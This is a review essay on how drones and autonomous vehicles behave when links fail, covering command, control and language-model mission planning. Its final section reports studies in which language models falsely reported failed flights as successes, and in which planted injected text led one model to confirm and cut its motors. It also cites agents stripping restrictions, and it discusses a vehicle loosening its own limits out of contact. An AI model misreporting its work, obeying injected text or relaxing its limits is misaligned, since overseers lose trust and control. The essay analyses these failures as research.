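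The search went wrong for a separate reason. The Army assumed that the drone must have crashed near where it lost its link, but it was flying across two states.

### A Reaper that followed the wrong plan faithfully

The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Reaper lost on 6 May 2017 shows the opposite failure, in which the software followed out-of-date instructions.

One crew flew the mission by satellite, and another, at the airfield, took over for the landing. Each had its own emergency route for the aircraft to follow if it lost the uplink. The landing crew took control at 20:03, and about a minute later its pilot followed the steps to send its emergency route. A message on the screen confirmed that the station was transmitting, but the aircraft never received the new route.

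The pilot then switched off the aircraft's satellite modem, a common practice that freed the mission crew for other work but left them unable to take back control of the aircraft. Over the next quarter of an hour, the pilot changed the altitude and starting point of the emergency route on the ground station and told the others that the route was good, but did not send either change to the aircraft.

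At 20:25, another Reaper transmitting at high power on the ground drowned out the downlink, so the landing crew could no longer see what their aircraft was doing. They followed the emergency procedure and also cut the uplink, so that the aircraft would fly its emergency route and come back into view.

The aircraft flew the mission crew's route. The crew had not deleted the waypoints the aircraft had already passed, so the route led far back into the mission area before turning for home. The first stretch of the route also kept the transmitters to the airfield switched off. The aircraft didn't have enough fuel to finish and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed, at a loss of $10.3 million.

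The same route would have been a sensible way home earlier in the day, when the aircraft was over the mission area. It became a bad plan when the aircraft reached the airfield, and the crew didn't know it was still the plan on board. Their screen showed what the ground station was sending, not what the aircraft had stored. If the aircraft had sent its stored route to the ground, the crew would have had 20 minutes to notice the error.

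| Aircraft | Preset | What happened | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Return to base | A software fault stopped the return | Execution |
| Shadow, 2017 | Not established | It flew on to Colorado | Probably execution |
| Reaper, May 2017 | Route home from the mission area | It flew the route after it was already home | Outdated plan |
| Reaper, on take-off | Continue the take-off | It drifted off the runway | Plan that ignored the drift |

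Engineers can test for the first kind of fault by cutting the link at difficult moments in a flight. This test doesn't reveal an outdated plan, because the drone still does what the test requires.

### Jamming removes the return route too

Those links failed by accident, but near the front in Ukraine the enemy cuts them on purpose. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, cites a Ukrainian commander's account of a zone about 25 km deep on each side of the front line where drones make movement close to suicidal. Other assessments put the depth at 15 to 20 km and widening. Inside this zone, jamming regularly cuts the operator's link.

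Matthew Corbett, an intelligence officer who leads a research team at West Point, writes for the Modern War Institute that in all but a few systems a person has to fly the drone and work its camera, so a jammed drone is useless. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link, and pictures from contested areas show treetops littered with cable. Others can finish some tasks by themselves.

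Most of this evidence comes from attack drones, and reconnaissance is in some ways harder. An attack drone that loses its link in the last few hundred metres may still hit its target if software can complete the approach. A reconnaissance drone's search is useless, however well flown, unless its findings reach a person.

Corbett adds that the enemy often degrades GPS as well, which undermines the most popular preset. In PX4, a drone can return only if it knows where it is and where home is. If a hovering drone loses its position fix on an automatic flight, it tries to return, then to land, and finally descends. It may therefore come down in the area it was sent to watch. A fixed-wing drone with a working airspeed sensor can keep estimating its position, but less and less accurately.

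### A list of places and a list of objects

Corbett proposes giving the drone a version of commander's intent before launch, so that it has a better option than returning home when it loses the radio link. This version relies mainly on key tasks, which Corbett considers the easiest part of intent to turn into machine instructions because they are discrete and well defined.

In the fictional example, a ground unit wants to find certain enemy systems, which its staff have ranked by importance. The staff have also marked the areas where they expect them. Jamming cuts off the drones soon after launch, and each one then works through its loaded tasks:

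1. It flies to the listed areas in order, using motion sensors and a map it builds from its surroundings if GPS is gone.
2. At each area, software compares the camera's pictures with the list of objects.
3. If it finds a match, the drone works out a grid reference from its own estimated position and the angle of view.
4. It flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it can transmit.
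5. The operator sends it out again with the same intent or a new one.

Corbett acknowledges that no single military drone yet does all of this. Language software can already extract tasks from written intent, but few people have tested it on military orders. Researchers have also not yet combined navigation without GPS with target recognition. An error in the drone's estimated position would carry over into every grid reference it reports.

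Flying back to report is better than an ordinary return because the drone goes back when it has found something. But at 90 km/h, a drone on the far side of a 25 km zone needs about 17 minutes to get back to the line and report, and a mobile launcher may have left by then. Meanwhile, nobody is watching the other areas. The flight back is also the only way to get new orders. Like asking the operator a question, it has drawbacks but can provide information, so a drone that finds nothing should still fly back from time to time.

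A more serious problem is that the proposal relies on tasks, which go out of date faster than the purpose behind them. Corbett's drone carries the tasks and the end state but not the wider reason for them, so if the tasks stop making sense, it has little basis for working out new ones. The proposal is more flexible than a fixed route, but it would still be at about the fourth type on Holder's scale of instructions, "search the buildings in an area for threats".

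### Permissions drawn on a map

Carey's weapons proposal limits what a machine may do by itself and leaves others to set its tasks. It starts from the claim that people near the front can no longer meaningfully approve each attack. Carey argues that commanders should instead decide in advance, by dividing the battlefield into cells, each with a risk classification, a maximum level of autonomy and a time window. Each machine has a certified rating for what it can do reliably. A highly rated system might act alone in an empty field between 10:00 and 11:00, while a lower-rated one near a hospital would need a person in control.

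The drone can do all this without a radio link because it carries the map and a clock. Its permissions change when it crosses a line on the map or when a time window closes. If an attack goes wrong, investigators can ask who classified the map cell and whether the classification was right at the time.

The same mechanism could govern an unarmed drone, for example by setting where it may leave its route, fly low or follow a vehicle. But one of Carey's safeguards works badly for surveillance. When a window expires, the system drops to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new designation. In that mode a weapon doesn't fire, but a drone in the air still has to hold, land or fly somewhere, and operators have lost aircraft doing each of these. Nobody can load a new designation while the link is down.

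A boundary is also only as reliable as the drone's estimate of its own position. Carey would bar a drone from operating autonomously in a cell if its position is more uncertain than the cell allows. Suppose the drone's position error grows by 600 metres an hour without GPS and the cell allows 300 metres. The drone then loses its permission after half an hour, even if its time limit is longer.

The margin also has to allow for stopping distance. PX4's ordinary boundary triggers a response only after the drone has crossed it, so if the drone must not cross a boundary, the manual recommends setting a second one inside it. For a drone that can hover, the gap between them should be at least v²/2a, where v is its top speed and a is its braking deceleration. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 38 metres. If its navigation error is 300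 metres, it should turn back about 340 metres before the outer boundary.

Carey concedes that the main work is getting the classifications right and keeping them right as the battle moves. That is hardest under jamming, when the proposal is most useful, because the drone is still flying with the map it had at take-off.

### Seven experts and a silent wingman

Experienced people disagree about what a drone should do when its link fails. For a 2023 study of fighter pilots' intent, researchers interviewed seven Swedish experts: four fighter pilots, a drone operator and two specialists in unmanned aircraft. Each took the role of a pilot in about 2040, in a country somewhere between peace and war, who was looking for possibly hostile vessels with an unmanned wingman. In the scenario, the wingman had entered the search area when the link between them failed without warning.

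Every respondent would first try to restore the link. If that failed, four would let the wingman carry on, two would abort the mission for safety, and one would consider destroying the wingman to protect the information on board. The researchers traced these answers through six levels, from the way a person frames the situation down to physical equipment.

| Level | Carry on (4) | Abort for safety (2) | Abort for secrecy (1) |
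|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Links fail, and the risk is acceptable | A danger to people below | A danger to secret information |
| Goal | Complete the mission | Keep people safe | Keep information secure |
| Values | Does the wingman still follow its plan? | Harm to people and property | Information is worth more than the aircraft |
| Plan | The existing search plan | A prepared emergency plan | A procedure for attacking a target |
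| Action | Track the wingman by radar | Controlled landing or crash | Find and shoot down the wingman |
| Equipment | Radar | Airfields and crash zones | Weapons |

The disagreement starts in the top row, and the rows below follow from it. All seven pilots had the same briefing, which gave the mission's purpose but didn't say how to rank the mission against safety and secrecy. Some pilots said the commander's intent should decide that balance. If so, the commander could remove much of the disagreement by ranking the three goals before take-off, which would also help whoever chooses the drone's preset.

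According to The Register, the US military used a fighter to shoot down its own Reaper drone over Afghanistan when the drone did not follow its lost-link routine. The fighter brought it down before it could cross the border.

The pilots who would carry on said they would watch the drone wingman on radar and treat any departure from its plan as a sign of a fault. A drone that showed initiative by leaving its search pattern for a good reason would therefore look faulty to them, so pilots would have to know beforehand which departures to expect.

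Seven interviews can't show how common each view is, and people may act differently in a real cockpit. The six levels describe how pilots reason, and a drone could not run them as a program. They are useful here for working out what to load before launch.

### An empty quarry, fog at the farm and families in the wood

An invented mission shows what each approach would leave undecided. A brigade will cross a bridge at noon, and its commander wants to know by 11:30 whether any rocket launchers are in range. A drone is to search a quarry, a farm and a wood, in that order. Jamming cuts its link at 10:00. It needs 17 minutes to fly back into contact from any of the three places, so it has to leave by 11:13 to report on time.

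| Surprise | List of tasks | Mapped permissions | Six-level analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quarry is empty | Go on to the farm | A detour is possible where the map allows it | The goal stands, but the plan needs changing |
| The farm is in fog | Look, find nothing, go on | The window may close while the drone waits | Speed and thoroughness need a ranking |
| Civilians are camping in the wood | Look for launchers only | The limits for an empty wood still apply | Safety may now outrank the mission |

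The staff's estimate of the quarry was wrong, which is a case of misread conditions. If fresh tracks led out of the northern gate, a scout who knew why the brigade cared about the quarry would probably follow them. The drone would fly to the farm instead, because tracks are not on its list. Its map might allow it to follow the tracks but gives it no reason to. If it did follow them, someone watching it on radar might conclude that it had failed.

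An empty quarry is also worth reporting. In Corbett's example, the drone flies back when it finds a listed object, but there is no provision for a search that finds nothing. At 11:30, the commander would have no report and could not tell whether there were no launchers or the drone had crashed. A fixed time for turning back would settle this, and the staff can load it before launch because it follows from the purpose.

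A list of completed tasks can mislead when conditions change, such as when fog covers the farm. Suppose the staff gave the farm a 50% chance of hiding a launcher, and the drone's camera would spot a launcher 90% of the time in clear air but 30% of the time in fog. If the drone looks and sees nothing, the chance that a launcher is there falls to 9% in clear air, but only to 41% in fog. A drone that simply marks the farm as searched would report both results the same way.

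The drone can also use these probabilities to compare its next moves, which it could not do with only a fixed order of visits or a map of permissions. If the wood has a 20% chance of hiding a launcher and the air there is clear, searching it has a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance of finding one. Searching the foggy farm again has about a 0.41 × 0.3 = 12% chance, if the second look is independent of the first. The drone should therefore go on to the wood, even though the launcher is more likely to be at the farm. If the fog lifts, a second look at the farm has a 37% chance of finding a launcher, and the drone should go back.

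Under Carey's scheme, the permission for the farm may run out while the drone waits for the fog to lift. A drone that navigates by matching the ground below to a map may lose its permission even sooner, because it can't do this in fog and its position becomes less certain.

Since the staff drew the map, families who fled the fighting have put up tents in the wood. The drone is unarmed, but Corbett points out that coordinates from a drone are likely to lead to lethal action by other units. If the drone finds a launcher 50 metres from the tents and its list of things to report contains only launchers, the artillery receives a grid reference and nothing about the people nearby. The staff could prevent this by adding people in civilian clothes to the list, even though the drone was not sent to find them.

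The map still shows the wood as empty and gives the drone broad permissions there. Carey expects software to eventually classify cells better than people can, and would welcome maps drafted by software, but wants a person to keep making the decision. When the radio link is jammed, the drone can't reach a person. One compromise is to let the drone tighten its own limits when it sees something the map left out, but never loosen them.

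Even that compromise depends on what the tighter limits cover. If they rule out low passes over the tents, the families are better off. But if they make the drone turn its camera away or leave, the commander learns nothing about the families and may order fire on a wood that the map still shows as empty. A restriction designed for a weapon can therefore put civilians in more danger when it is applied to a surveillance drone.

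## A fictional evacuation vehicle and the argument for "meaningful human command"

A machine that has lost its radio link may be unable to carry out its task without breaking one of the limits its commander set. *Meaningful Human Command*, an April 2026 book chapter by Adam Hepworth, Zena Assaad, Austin Wyatt and Hussein Abbass, argues that the machine should then act on the commander's intent, much as a human subordinate would. The chapter illustrates this with a story about a fictional self-driving ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle is not a drone and the story is not a test of any real system, but it includes the wording of the order and the length of each delay, so readers can check the vehicle's choices against both.

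### Why command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a machine's actions and can intervene in them. The operator doesn't have to steer, but needs enough information and time to step in. Under meaningful human command, the commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine works out the rest. The argument for the change rests on four premises:

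1. Close supervision needs a steady radio link, which an enemy can attack.
2. Waiting for a person removes much of the speed that makes autonomous machines worth having.
3. Armed forces already assign responsibility through command, without requiring officers to watch everything their subordinates do.
4. A machine can represent a commander's intent well enough to stay within it.

The first three premises are fairly easy to accept. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that even when a person supervises, time pressure may make the oversight more formal than meaningful. The fourth needs evidence, which a story can't provide.

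The contrast with control also depends on a narrow definition of control. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* It wanted attack planners to have adequate information, a person to take a positive action to start an attack, and someone to be accountable. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe this as a demand for control over individual attacks. It did not require a person to approve each turn a vehicle makes.

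Later accounts are broader still. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) credits the standard philosophical version to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. In that version, a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its results can be traced to a person who understood what it could do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of people having control over a mission's purpose, boundaries and morally important classifications "rather than over every drone movement". This is very close to what Hepworth and colleagues call command.

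People still disagree about whether somebody must be able to intervene while the machine is acting. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and switch them off in time. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that even weapons that select and engage targets without live oversight can be permissible. International rules don't settle this question for a surveillance drone. The UN expert group's draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target, and the talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

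Kate Devitt had coined the phrase "meaningful human command" in a 2023 chapter of the same name, which proposes a different method, the "advance control directive". A commander works through likely situations in simulation and authorises the machine's responses before it leaves. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt concedes that ample evidence shows these medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody discussed.

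Hepworth and colleagues avoid that problem by letting the machine interpret the intent when something unforeseen happens, but they then have to trust its interpretation.

### The order and the fallen tree

In the story, a soldier needs urgent surgery, but enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander turns to the vehicle instead, which offers three routes.

| Route | Speed | Risk of detection | Main drawback |
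|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | Fastest | High | May draw fire onto the rest of the unit |
| Partly covered track | Between the two | Moderate | Debris often blocks it |
| Concealed route | Much slower | Low | Steep, and may exhaust the vehicle's energy |

The commander chooses the partly covered track and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must "notify me with a recommendation".

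The track is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises dust that could give it away. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3% to the journey, and sends a short message. The commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best way round adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through. It sends a second message and starts the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

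### Whether the detour obeyed the order

Whether the vehicle obeyed depends on what the commander meant by "notify me". If it meant "send me a message", the vehicle obeyed. If it meant "make sure I know before you go", the vehicle tried to obey but failed because the notice arrived late. If it meant "wait for my approval", the vehicle disobeyed.

The order doesn't mention approval, but Hepworth and colleagues treat 5% as the limit of the vehicle's authority and describe the detour as originally unapproved. Under the U.S. Army manual, human subordinates should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. An officer trained this way might well have read the order as requiring a report. A machine needs to be told which reading applies and what to do if nobody answers.

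The detour served the commander's intent, however that intent is interpreted. The vehicle couldn't pass the tree, and waiting beside it would have delayed surgery. A dash across open ground might have kept the delay under 5%, but it would have exposed the vehicle, and the order ranked concealment above speed.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the vehicle's message mentioned a higher risk of mechanical failure on the detour, and the order set no limit on that risk. A breakdown out of radio contact, with an unconscious passenger, would be far worse than a few minutes' delay. Second, an earlier message had got through, so the radio had worked in at least one place behind the vehicle. If that place was 30 seconds away, the vehicle should probably have gone back to ask.

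The commander's approval doesn't resolve either doubt. The vehicle was already partway through the detour when the approval came, and turning back might have taken longer than finishing. A commander could sensibly approve the rest of a detour that they would have refused at the start.

### What a 5% limit measures

If the planned journey takes an hour, the limit is 3 minutes. The detour adds 4 minutes 12 seconds, and the slower driving in the dust adds between 1 minute 12 seconds and 1 minute 48 seconds.

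It isn't clear whether the 7% includes the time already lost to dust. If it does, the detour itself adds only 4 to 5%, and the vehicle didn't need to report it. If it doesn't, the journey is now 9 to 10% longer than planned. The order counts only delays from leaving the route, though a minute lost to dust matters just as much to the soldier. If the limit applies to each detour separately, the vehicle could take five detours of 4% each and add 12 minutes to the journey without having to notify the commander.

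A limit on total delay would fix this, but a percentage limit would still not depend on the soldier's condition. A three-minute delay hardly matters if the surgeons have two hours to spare, but it may be fatal if they have only two minutes. A better limit would be a latest arrival time, which the vehicle could revise using the vital signs it already receives.

Even a poorly chosen threshold can be useful as a trigger for reviewing a command. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, point out that a machine that questioned every command would be inefficient. One of their designs waits until a threshold is crossed, such as a low battery level, before checking whether a command is feasible, safe, lawful and efficient.

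Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes what the machine might do next, using guide dogs that refuse to lead their owners into traffic as a model. For the vehicle at the tree, the steps would be:

1. Recall the standing goals, such as keeping people safe.
2. Identify the immediate instruction, which is to follow the covered track.
3. Infer the commander's plan, which is to reach the surgeons unseen.
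4. Check whether following the instruction still fits the plan and the goals.
5. If it doesn't, propose something else, ask, or override the instruction.

One of Mirsky's examples is a self-driving car that breaks a speed limit because its passenger is having a medical crisis. This closely resembles the detour, but Mirsky would first study such behaviour where everyone shares the same goals and the machine's boundaries are clear, two conditions that a battlefield often lacks.

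### If approval never comes

Suppose the vehicle takes the detour and the commander never replies. The decision at the tree was as good or bad as before, because the vehicle had the same information when it decided. If another tree blocks the detour, however, the vehicle has to decide again without the commander, and the story includes no limit on how far it may depart from the order while out of contact.

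The commander could set one in advance. For example, the vehicle might need to ask before adding more than 5%. If nobody answers, it could add up to 15%, and beyond that it would head for the nearest friendly post. It should also keep trying to report. If the commander then refuses the detour, the vehicle should compare the routes from where it is now, since going back to the tree may only waste more time.

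### If the detour exposes other troops

Now suppose the detour passes a hillside where eight soldiers are hiding, and the vehicle's dust could reveal them. Waiting until the radio works would lower the casualty's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Taking the detour would raise each hidden soldier's risk of death by 2 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.1 lives from waiting and 0.16 from the detour, so the detour is worse, although it takes the same time as before.

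The 5% limit doesn't capture the difference, and the vehicle may have no data showing that anyone is on the hillside. If the commander knows people are there, the safest course is to load a no-entry zone that applies even when the radio fails.

Slavkovik and colleagues offer a further reason for a fixed limit. They would often let users override a machine's refusal when users endanger only themselves, but not when they endanger people nearby, who, like the hidden soldiers, can't consent to the risk. The rule doesn't fully apply in war, because commanders have the authority to risk some soldiers to save others. But someone with authority over both groups must make that choice, and the vehicle was given authority only over a route.

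### If silence means the priorities have changed

The vehicle in the story treats the failed message as a sign of a radio dead zone. But the commander might have ordered radio silence because the whole unit now needs to stay hidden. In that case, the vehicle's repeated messages would be a mistake, and the detour might be too.

Suppose there was a 5% chance of such an order. If the radio normally fails 20% of the time on this stretch, the chance that silence means a change of priorities is

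0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%.

If a map shows that the radio fails there 95% of the time anyway, the same calculation gives about 5%, so the vehicle can infer almost nothing from the silence. A map of radio coverage would therefore help it interpret the commander's intent. A broadcast at fixed times would help more, because the vehicle could listen for new priorities without transmitting.

In the story, the vehicle relaxes its limits when it loses contact so that it can complete the mission. On Michael Carey's battlefield map, permissions instead shrink when nobody renews them. Relaxing the limits makes sense in the story because a soldier may die if the vehicle stops. But if losing contact loosens a machine's limits, an enemy can loosen them on purpose by jamming its communications.

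### Can a machine understand intent?

Robert Bunker, a security scholar, assessed in 2020 which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues revised the assessment.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, in the sense that the commander can have confidence in how it functions |
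| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The paper offers the story as a basis for the revision to "meaningful human command", but this reasoning is circular. The vehicle interprets the commander correctly because the story's writers made it do so. The paper also acknowledges that researchers have not yet measured, formalised or even defined a machine's side of shared understanding.

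The AUSA summary of Bunker's paper quotes the objection that machines don't understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". A vehicle finding its way round a tree has to account for the risk of revealing other soldiers, and give that risk roughly the right weight, but it probably doesn't need to understand honour to do so. Human subordinates also have trouble with intent. Captain Bill Shafley, who writes about naval operations, calls commander's intent "nebulous" and rarely understandable, so some failures will come from the statement of intent rather than the machine.

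A vehicle can also behave well without understanding its order. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might take this for loyalty, but the vehicle does it because its reward formula happens to favour familiar data. Similarly, a vehicle might take the right detour because it understands the order's purpose, or only because it gives travel time a low weight. Testers could find out which by giving it one order and many surprises, including the hidden soldiers, and having the commander who wrote the order grade its choices.

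### Predictability and accountability

Hepworth and colleagues want to shape the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences, and to give commanders realistic practice with it, rather than predict everything it will do. This seems reasonable if the vehicle is certain to stay within its constraints, because a commander can then accept not knowing its exact path. But the vehicle in the story relaxes its constraints, so the commander also needs to know which ones it can relax and by how much.

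*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces the idea of a "responsibility gap" to Matthias, who argued that nobody can be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour nobody could have predicted. Hepworth and colleagues reply that there is always a chain of responsibility, because people design, approve and deploy the machine.

Having a chain of people involved in a decision doesn't guarantee that any of them is morally responsible for the result. Devitt holds that a person is morally responsible only if they were free to decide, knew enough and could reasonably have foreseen the result. The commander in the story could have foreseen a blocked track, because the vehicle had warned about debris. If neither the commander nor the designers could have known about the soldiers on the hillside, it is much harder to say who is morally responsible for their deaths.

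In the U.S. Army, commanders are solely responsible for what subordinates do with delegated authority, but subordinates are accountable to their commanders. An officer who takes a reckless detour can be questioned, punished or dismissed. When a machine replaces the officer, that accountability disappears. A detailed log helps investigators reconstruct events, but *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that accountability still requires a human who must answer for them.

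Making commanders legally responsible does not close the gap either. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is mainly about cyber attacks, argues that a delay between authorising an action and carrying it out lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. A fast machine may also cause harm without first producing any warning that the commander could be blamed for ignoring.

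In a Lieber Institute article, Carey suggests a partial answer, which is that commanders can be held responsible only for judgements they actually make. In the story, the commander would be responsible for choosing the 5% limit, but not for the vehicle's decision to exceed it when the radio failed, because the commander never said what should happen then. Requiring commanders to include that in the order would improve both accountability and the vehicle's behaviour.

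### What carries over to a surveillance drone

The lessons about writing orders apply almost unchanged to a drone. Its commander should make clear whether "notify" means "ask", add delays together, rank the limits, and decide in advance what the drone may do if no one replies. The vehicle's bold approach suits a drone less well, because a drone that waits or turns back may lose only a few minutes of pictures.

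Let r be the chance that the commander would refuse a departure from the plan. Let W be the loss from waiting if the commander would have approved, and H the harm from going ahead if the commander would have refused. Going ahead without approval is better than waiting if

r < W / (W + H).

For the wounded soldier, W and H might both be 10, so the vehicle should go ahead if the chance of refusal is below 50%. For a drone on a routine patrol, W might be 1 and H still 10, so the drone should go ahead only if the chance of refusal is below about 9%.

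Existing drones are cautious in this way. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes the U.S. Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses its link. A drone may also be able to climb until the radio works again, so it could ask its commander more easily than a vehicle under the trees could.

But a drone has nobody on board, so its commander may be willing to lose it. Devitt notes that a close view of the enemy may be worth having a small drone shot down. Waiting can also become dangerous. In the mountain pass, a battalion is relying on the drone for warning, so W is again measured in lives.

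The commander of that drone might therefore order it to ask permission before leaving the ridge for the valley, and to stay on the ridge if nobody answers. If fog hides the road and the convoy could arrive within half an hour, the drone may enter the valley without an answer. It must never cross the border, whether or not the radio works.

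## Language models that turn orders into drone missions

The commander in the mountain pass could write that conditional order in a few sentences. It would begin "Watch the road from the ridge until noon, and warn the battalion in time if a convoy comes," followed by the rules about the valley and the border.

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can turn a written order into a drone flight, so nobody has to draw a route or set weights. Several research groups tested such systems in 2026, mostly in simulation. They usually measured whether the drone carried out the mission as written, which can differ from what a commander needs.

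### From sentences to flight commands

The software first works out what the order asks for. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), a model reduces each spoken command to one of 13 actions (such as "survey" or "abort"), the drone or team that should do it, details such as a place or a camera, and a confidence score. If the action is unclear, the software marks it as unknown. It rejects actions the drone can't perform at that moment, such as landing when it isn't flying.

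Next, the model makes a plan and turns it into a form the drone can execute. *PEACE* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, the model writes a program or a structured plan, and ordinary control software carries it out. In the other, the software calls the model again at every step, which lets the model use new information but makes the drone wait for each response.

A person or another program then checks the result, and the model revises it if something is wrong. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), operators can correct how the software interprets the map, breaks down the task and assigns subtasks to drones.

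The order for the pass could lose something at every step.

| Step | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the order | The model notes that the drone must warn the battalion in time | It keeps "watch the road" and drops the warning |
| Plan | The drone starts on the ridge and looks out for fog | Nobody gave the model a forecast, so it plans for clear air |
| Write code or call commands | The drone asks first, but moves without an answer in the one exception | The program waits for an answer in every case |
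| Check | The checker simulates fog, silence and both together | It simulates only clear air with a working radio |
| Revise | The model corrects the fault and keeps every limit | It shortens the route by crossing the border |
| Report | "Fog hid the road from ten o'clock" | "Mission complete, no convoy seen" |

Losing the warning is probably the hardest of these errors to catch later, because a checker that receives only the shortened order will find that the drone watched the road as instructed. Losing a limit during revision is also a realistic worry. *LHAW* (2026), a study of general software agents given incomplete instructions, observed agents cutting corners and removing restrictions.

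### Comparing flight records with the model's own report

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let language models fly drones through 98 commands and queries. Their "harness" is a software loop that sends the model a mission, carries out the commands the model calls and returns the results until the model signals that it has finished. A separate server checks every command and rejects any that breaks a limit on height, speed or location.

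The ten missions included flying a 60-metre square, flying to the nearest hospital and back, and surveying an area through 16 waypoints. Ramos Silva and Burke judged each flight from records that the model could not alter, and noted separately what the model reported. They scored 1,037 flights, including 27 with real quadcopters in netted cages. In total, 124 flights failed, and the models reported 62 of those failures as successes.

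For five of the 62 claims, the server had wrongly reported that the mission was complete. For another 23, it had sent a true message that was easy to misread, most often "success" when it had accepted a movement command but the aircraft had not yet moved. Nothing from the server supported the other 34. One model's output included the aircraft's position, which was 1,209 metres from the launch point, right beside a statement that the mission was complete.

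How far a commander can rely on a report of success depends on how often missions fail. Let f be the share of missions that fail and m the share of failures that the model reports as successes. If the model reports every real success correctly, the share of its success reports that are false is

fm / (1 − f + fm).

Overall, 12% of missions failed and half of those failures were reported as successes, so about 6% of success reports were false. If a mission fails two times out of three and half of the failures are still misreported, half of its success reports will be false. Models supervising the long survey failed about that often, passing three of nine flights.

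Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that tracks the mission should also report whether it is finished. In the pass example, that component could confirm that the drone reached the ridge and stayed until noon, but not that the camera saw the road. A report of "no convoy" would therefore also need a record of what was visible, as in the search of the foggy farm.

Staying until noon is difficult for these models because they have no clock and can let time pass only by calling another command. When the mission required a hover of about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 simulated flights came within two seconds of that. The main score did not count hover time, and by that score eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of the routine missions on one of the two autopilots. When the same flights were scored with hover time included, only one model did.

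The pass rates may also be slightly too high. After fixing faults in their own server, the researchers flew some missions again but replaced only failed flights, and a second try can succeed by luck alone.

Fixed limits worked much better than the models' own reports. In 110 flights, the order was to fly to a point 50 km away, outside the drone's permitted area. The models declined 48 times, and the server blocked the command the other 62. A safeguard that depended on the model was weaker. When a model called a dangerous command, the server sent it a warning and a one-time code to return as confirmation. The researchers planted text in the models' input that instructed them to cut the motors, and one model, running with its reasoning switched off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials. The border in the pass should therefore be set as a limit in the server as well as stated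 in the order.

The server can also store a whole mission, which helps if the link is lost. A simple script with no language model started a 38-minute survey, and the drone completed it even though the script was disconnected for four minutes. Storing the mission protects the default plan from an interruption, but it doesn't help the drone judge whether the plan still makes sense.

The script outperformed the models on missions fixed in advance. It was faster, and it passed all the routine missions on both autopilots once the faults in the server were fixed. A model is more useful when the order leaves something open, such as the location of the nearest hospital. Of 51 flights, 37 completed the hospital mission. Ramos Silva and Burke did not test ambiguous orders or a change of plan in flight, although they acknowledge that such tests would show more directly what a model adds.

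### Giving the model local knowledge

A model can't plan around a building or a flat battery that nobody has told it about. Astu and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroGen*, tested how much it helps to put such facts in the prompt, the text the model receives. Their software adds four kinds of information to the user's request:

- general rules, a list of available commands and example programs
- facts about the drone, such as its battery life and sensors
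- the image-recognition software and computers available
- the surroundings, including obstacles and permitted flight corridors

The model then writes the whole program in one pass. Users described five missions in 70 to 102 words each: delivering packages, surveying a farm, inspecting a cable, inspecting radio towers, and finding and following a person in a safety vest. The model attempted each mission five times with each version of the prompt.

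| Information in the prompt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| General rules, commands and examples | 8% |
| The same, plus the drone and its surroundings | 24% |
| The same, plus the drone and available software | 60% |
| The same, plus available software and surroundings | 80% |
| All four kinds | 100% |

Different missions depended on different information. The model couldn't reliably route a delivery around obstacles without information about the surroundings. When it lacked information about the drone, it could choose a height or search pattern that made the camera miss the towers. Every mission failed when the researchers removed the examples.

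For the pass, this suggests that the prompt should include a fog forecast along with the commander's purpose. But AeroGen reads this information before it writes the program, and Astu and Simmhan did not test replanning in flight or failed communications. If fog arrives after take-off, the program can respond only if it already includes instructions for fog.

The test for success depended on the request. When the request fixed the route, the drone had to stay within 0.2 metres of an expected path. When it stated only a goal, the flight had to meet a list of conditions, such as covering the area, running the right detection software and returning before the battery ran out. The second test comes closer to measuring whether a flight served its purpose, because it allows for several good routes. But the researchers chose the conditions, and the requests already contained answers to some of the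 difficult questions. For example, the delivery request included an instruction to abandon the deliveries and return if the battery was about to run out, so the model never had to decide whether the packages or the aircraft mattered more.

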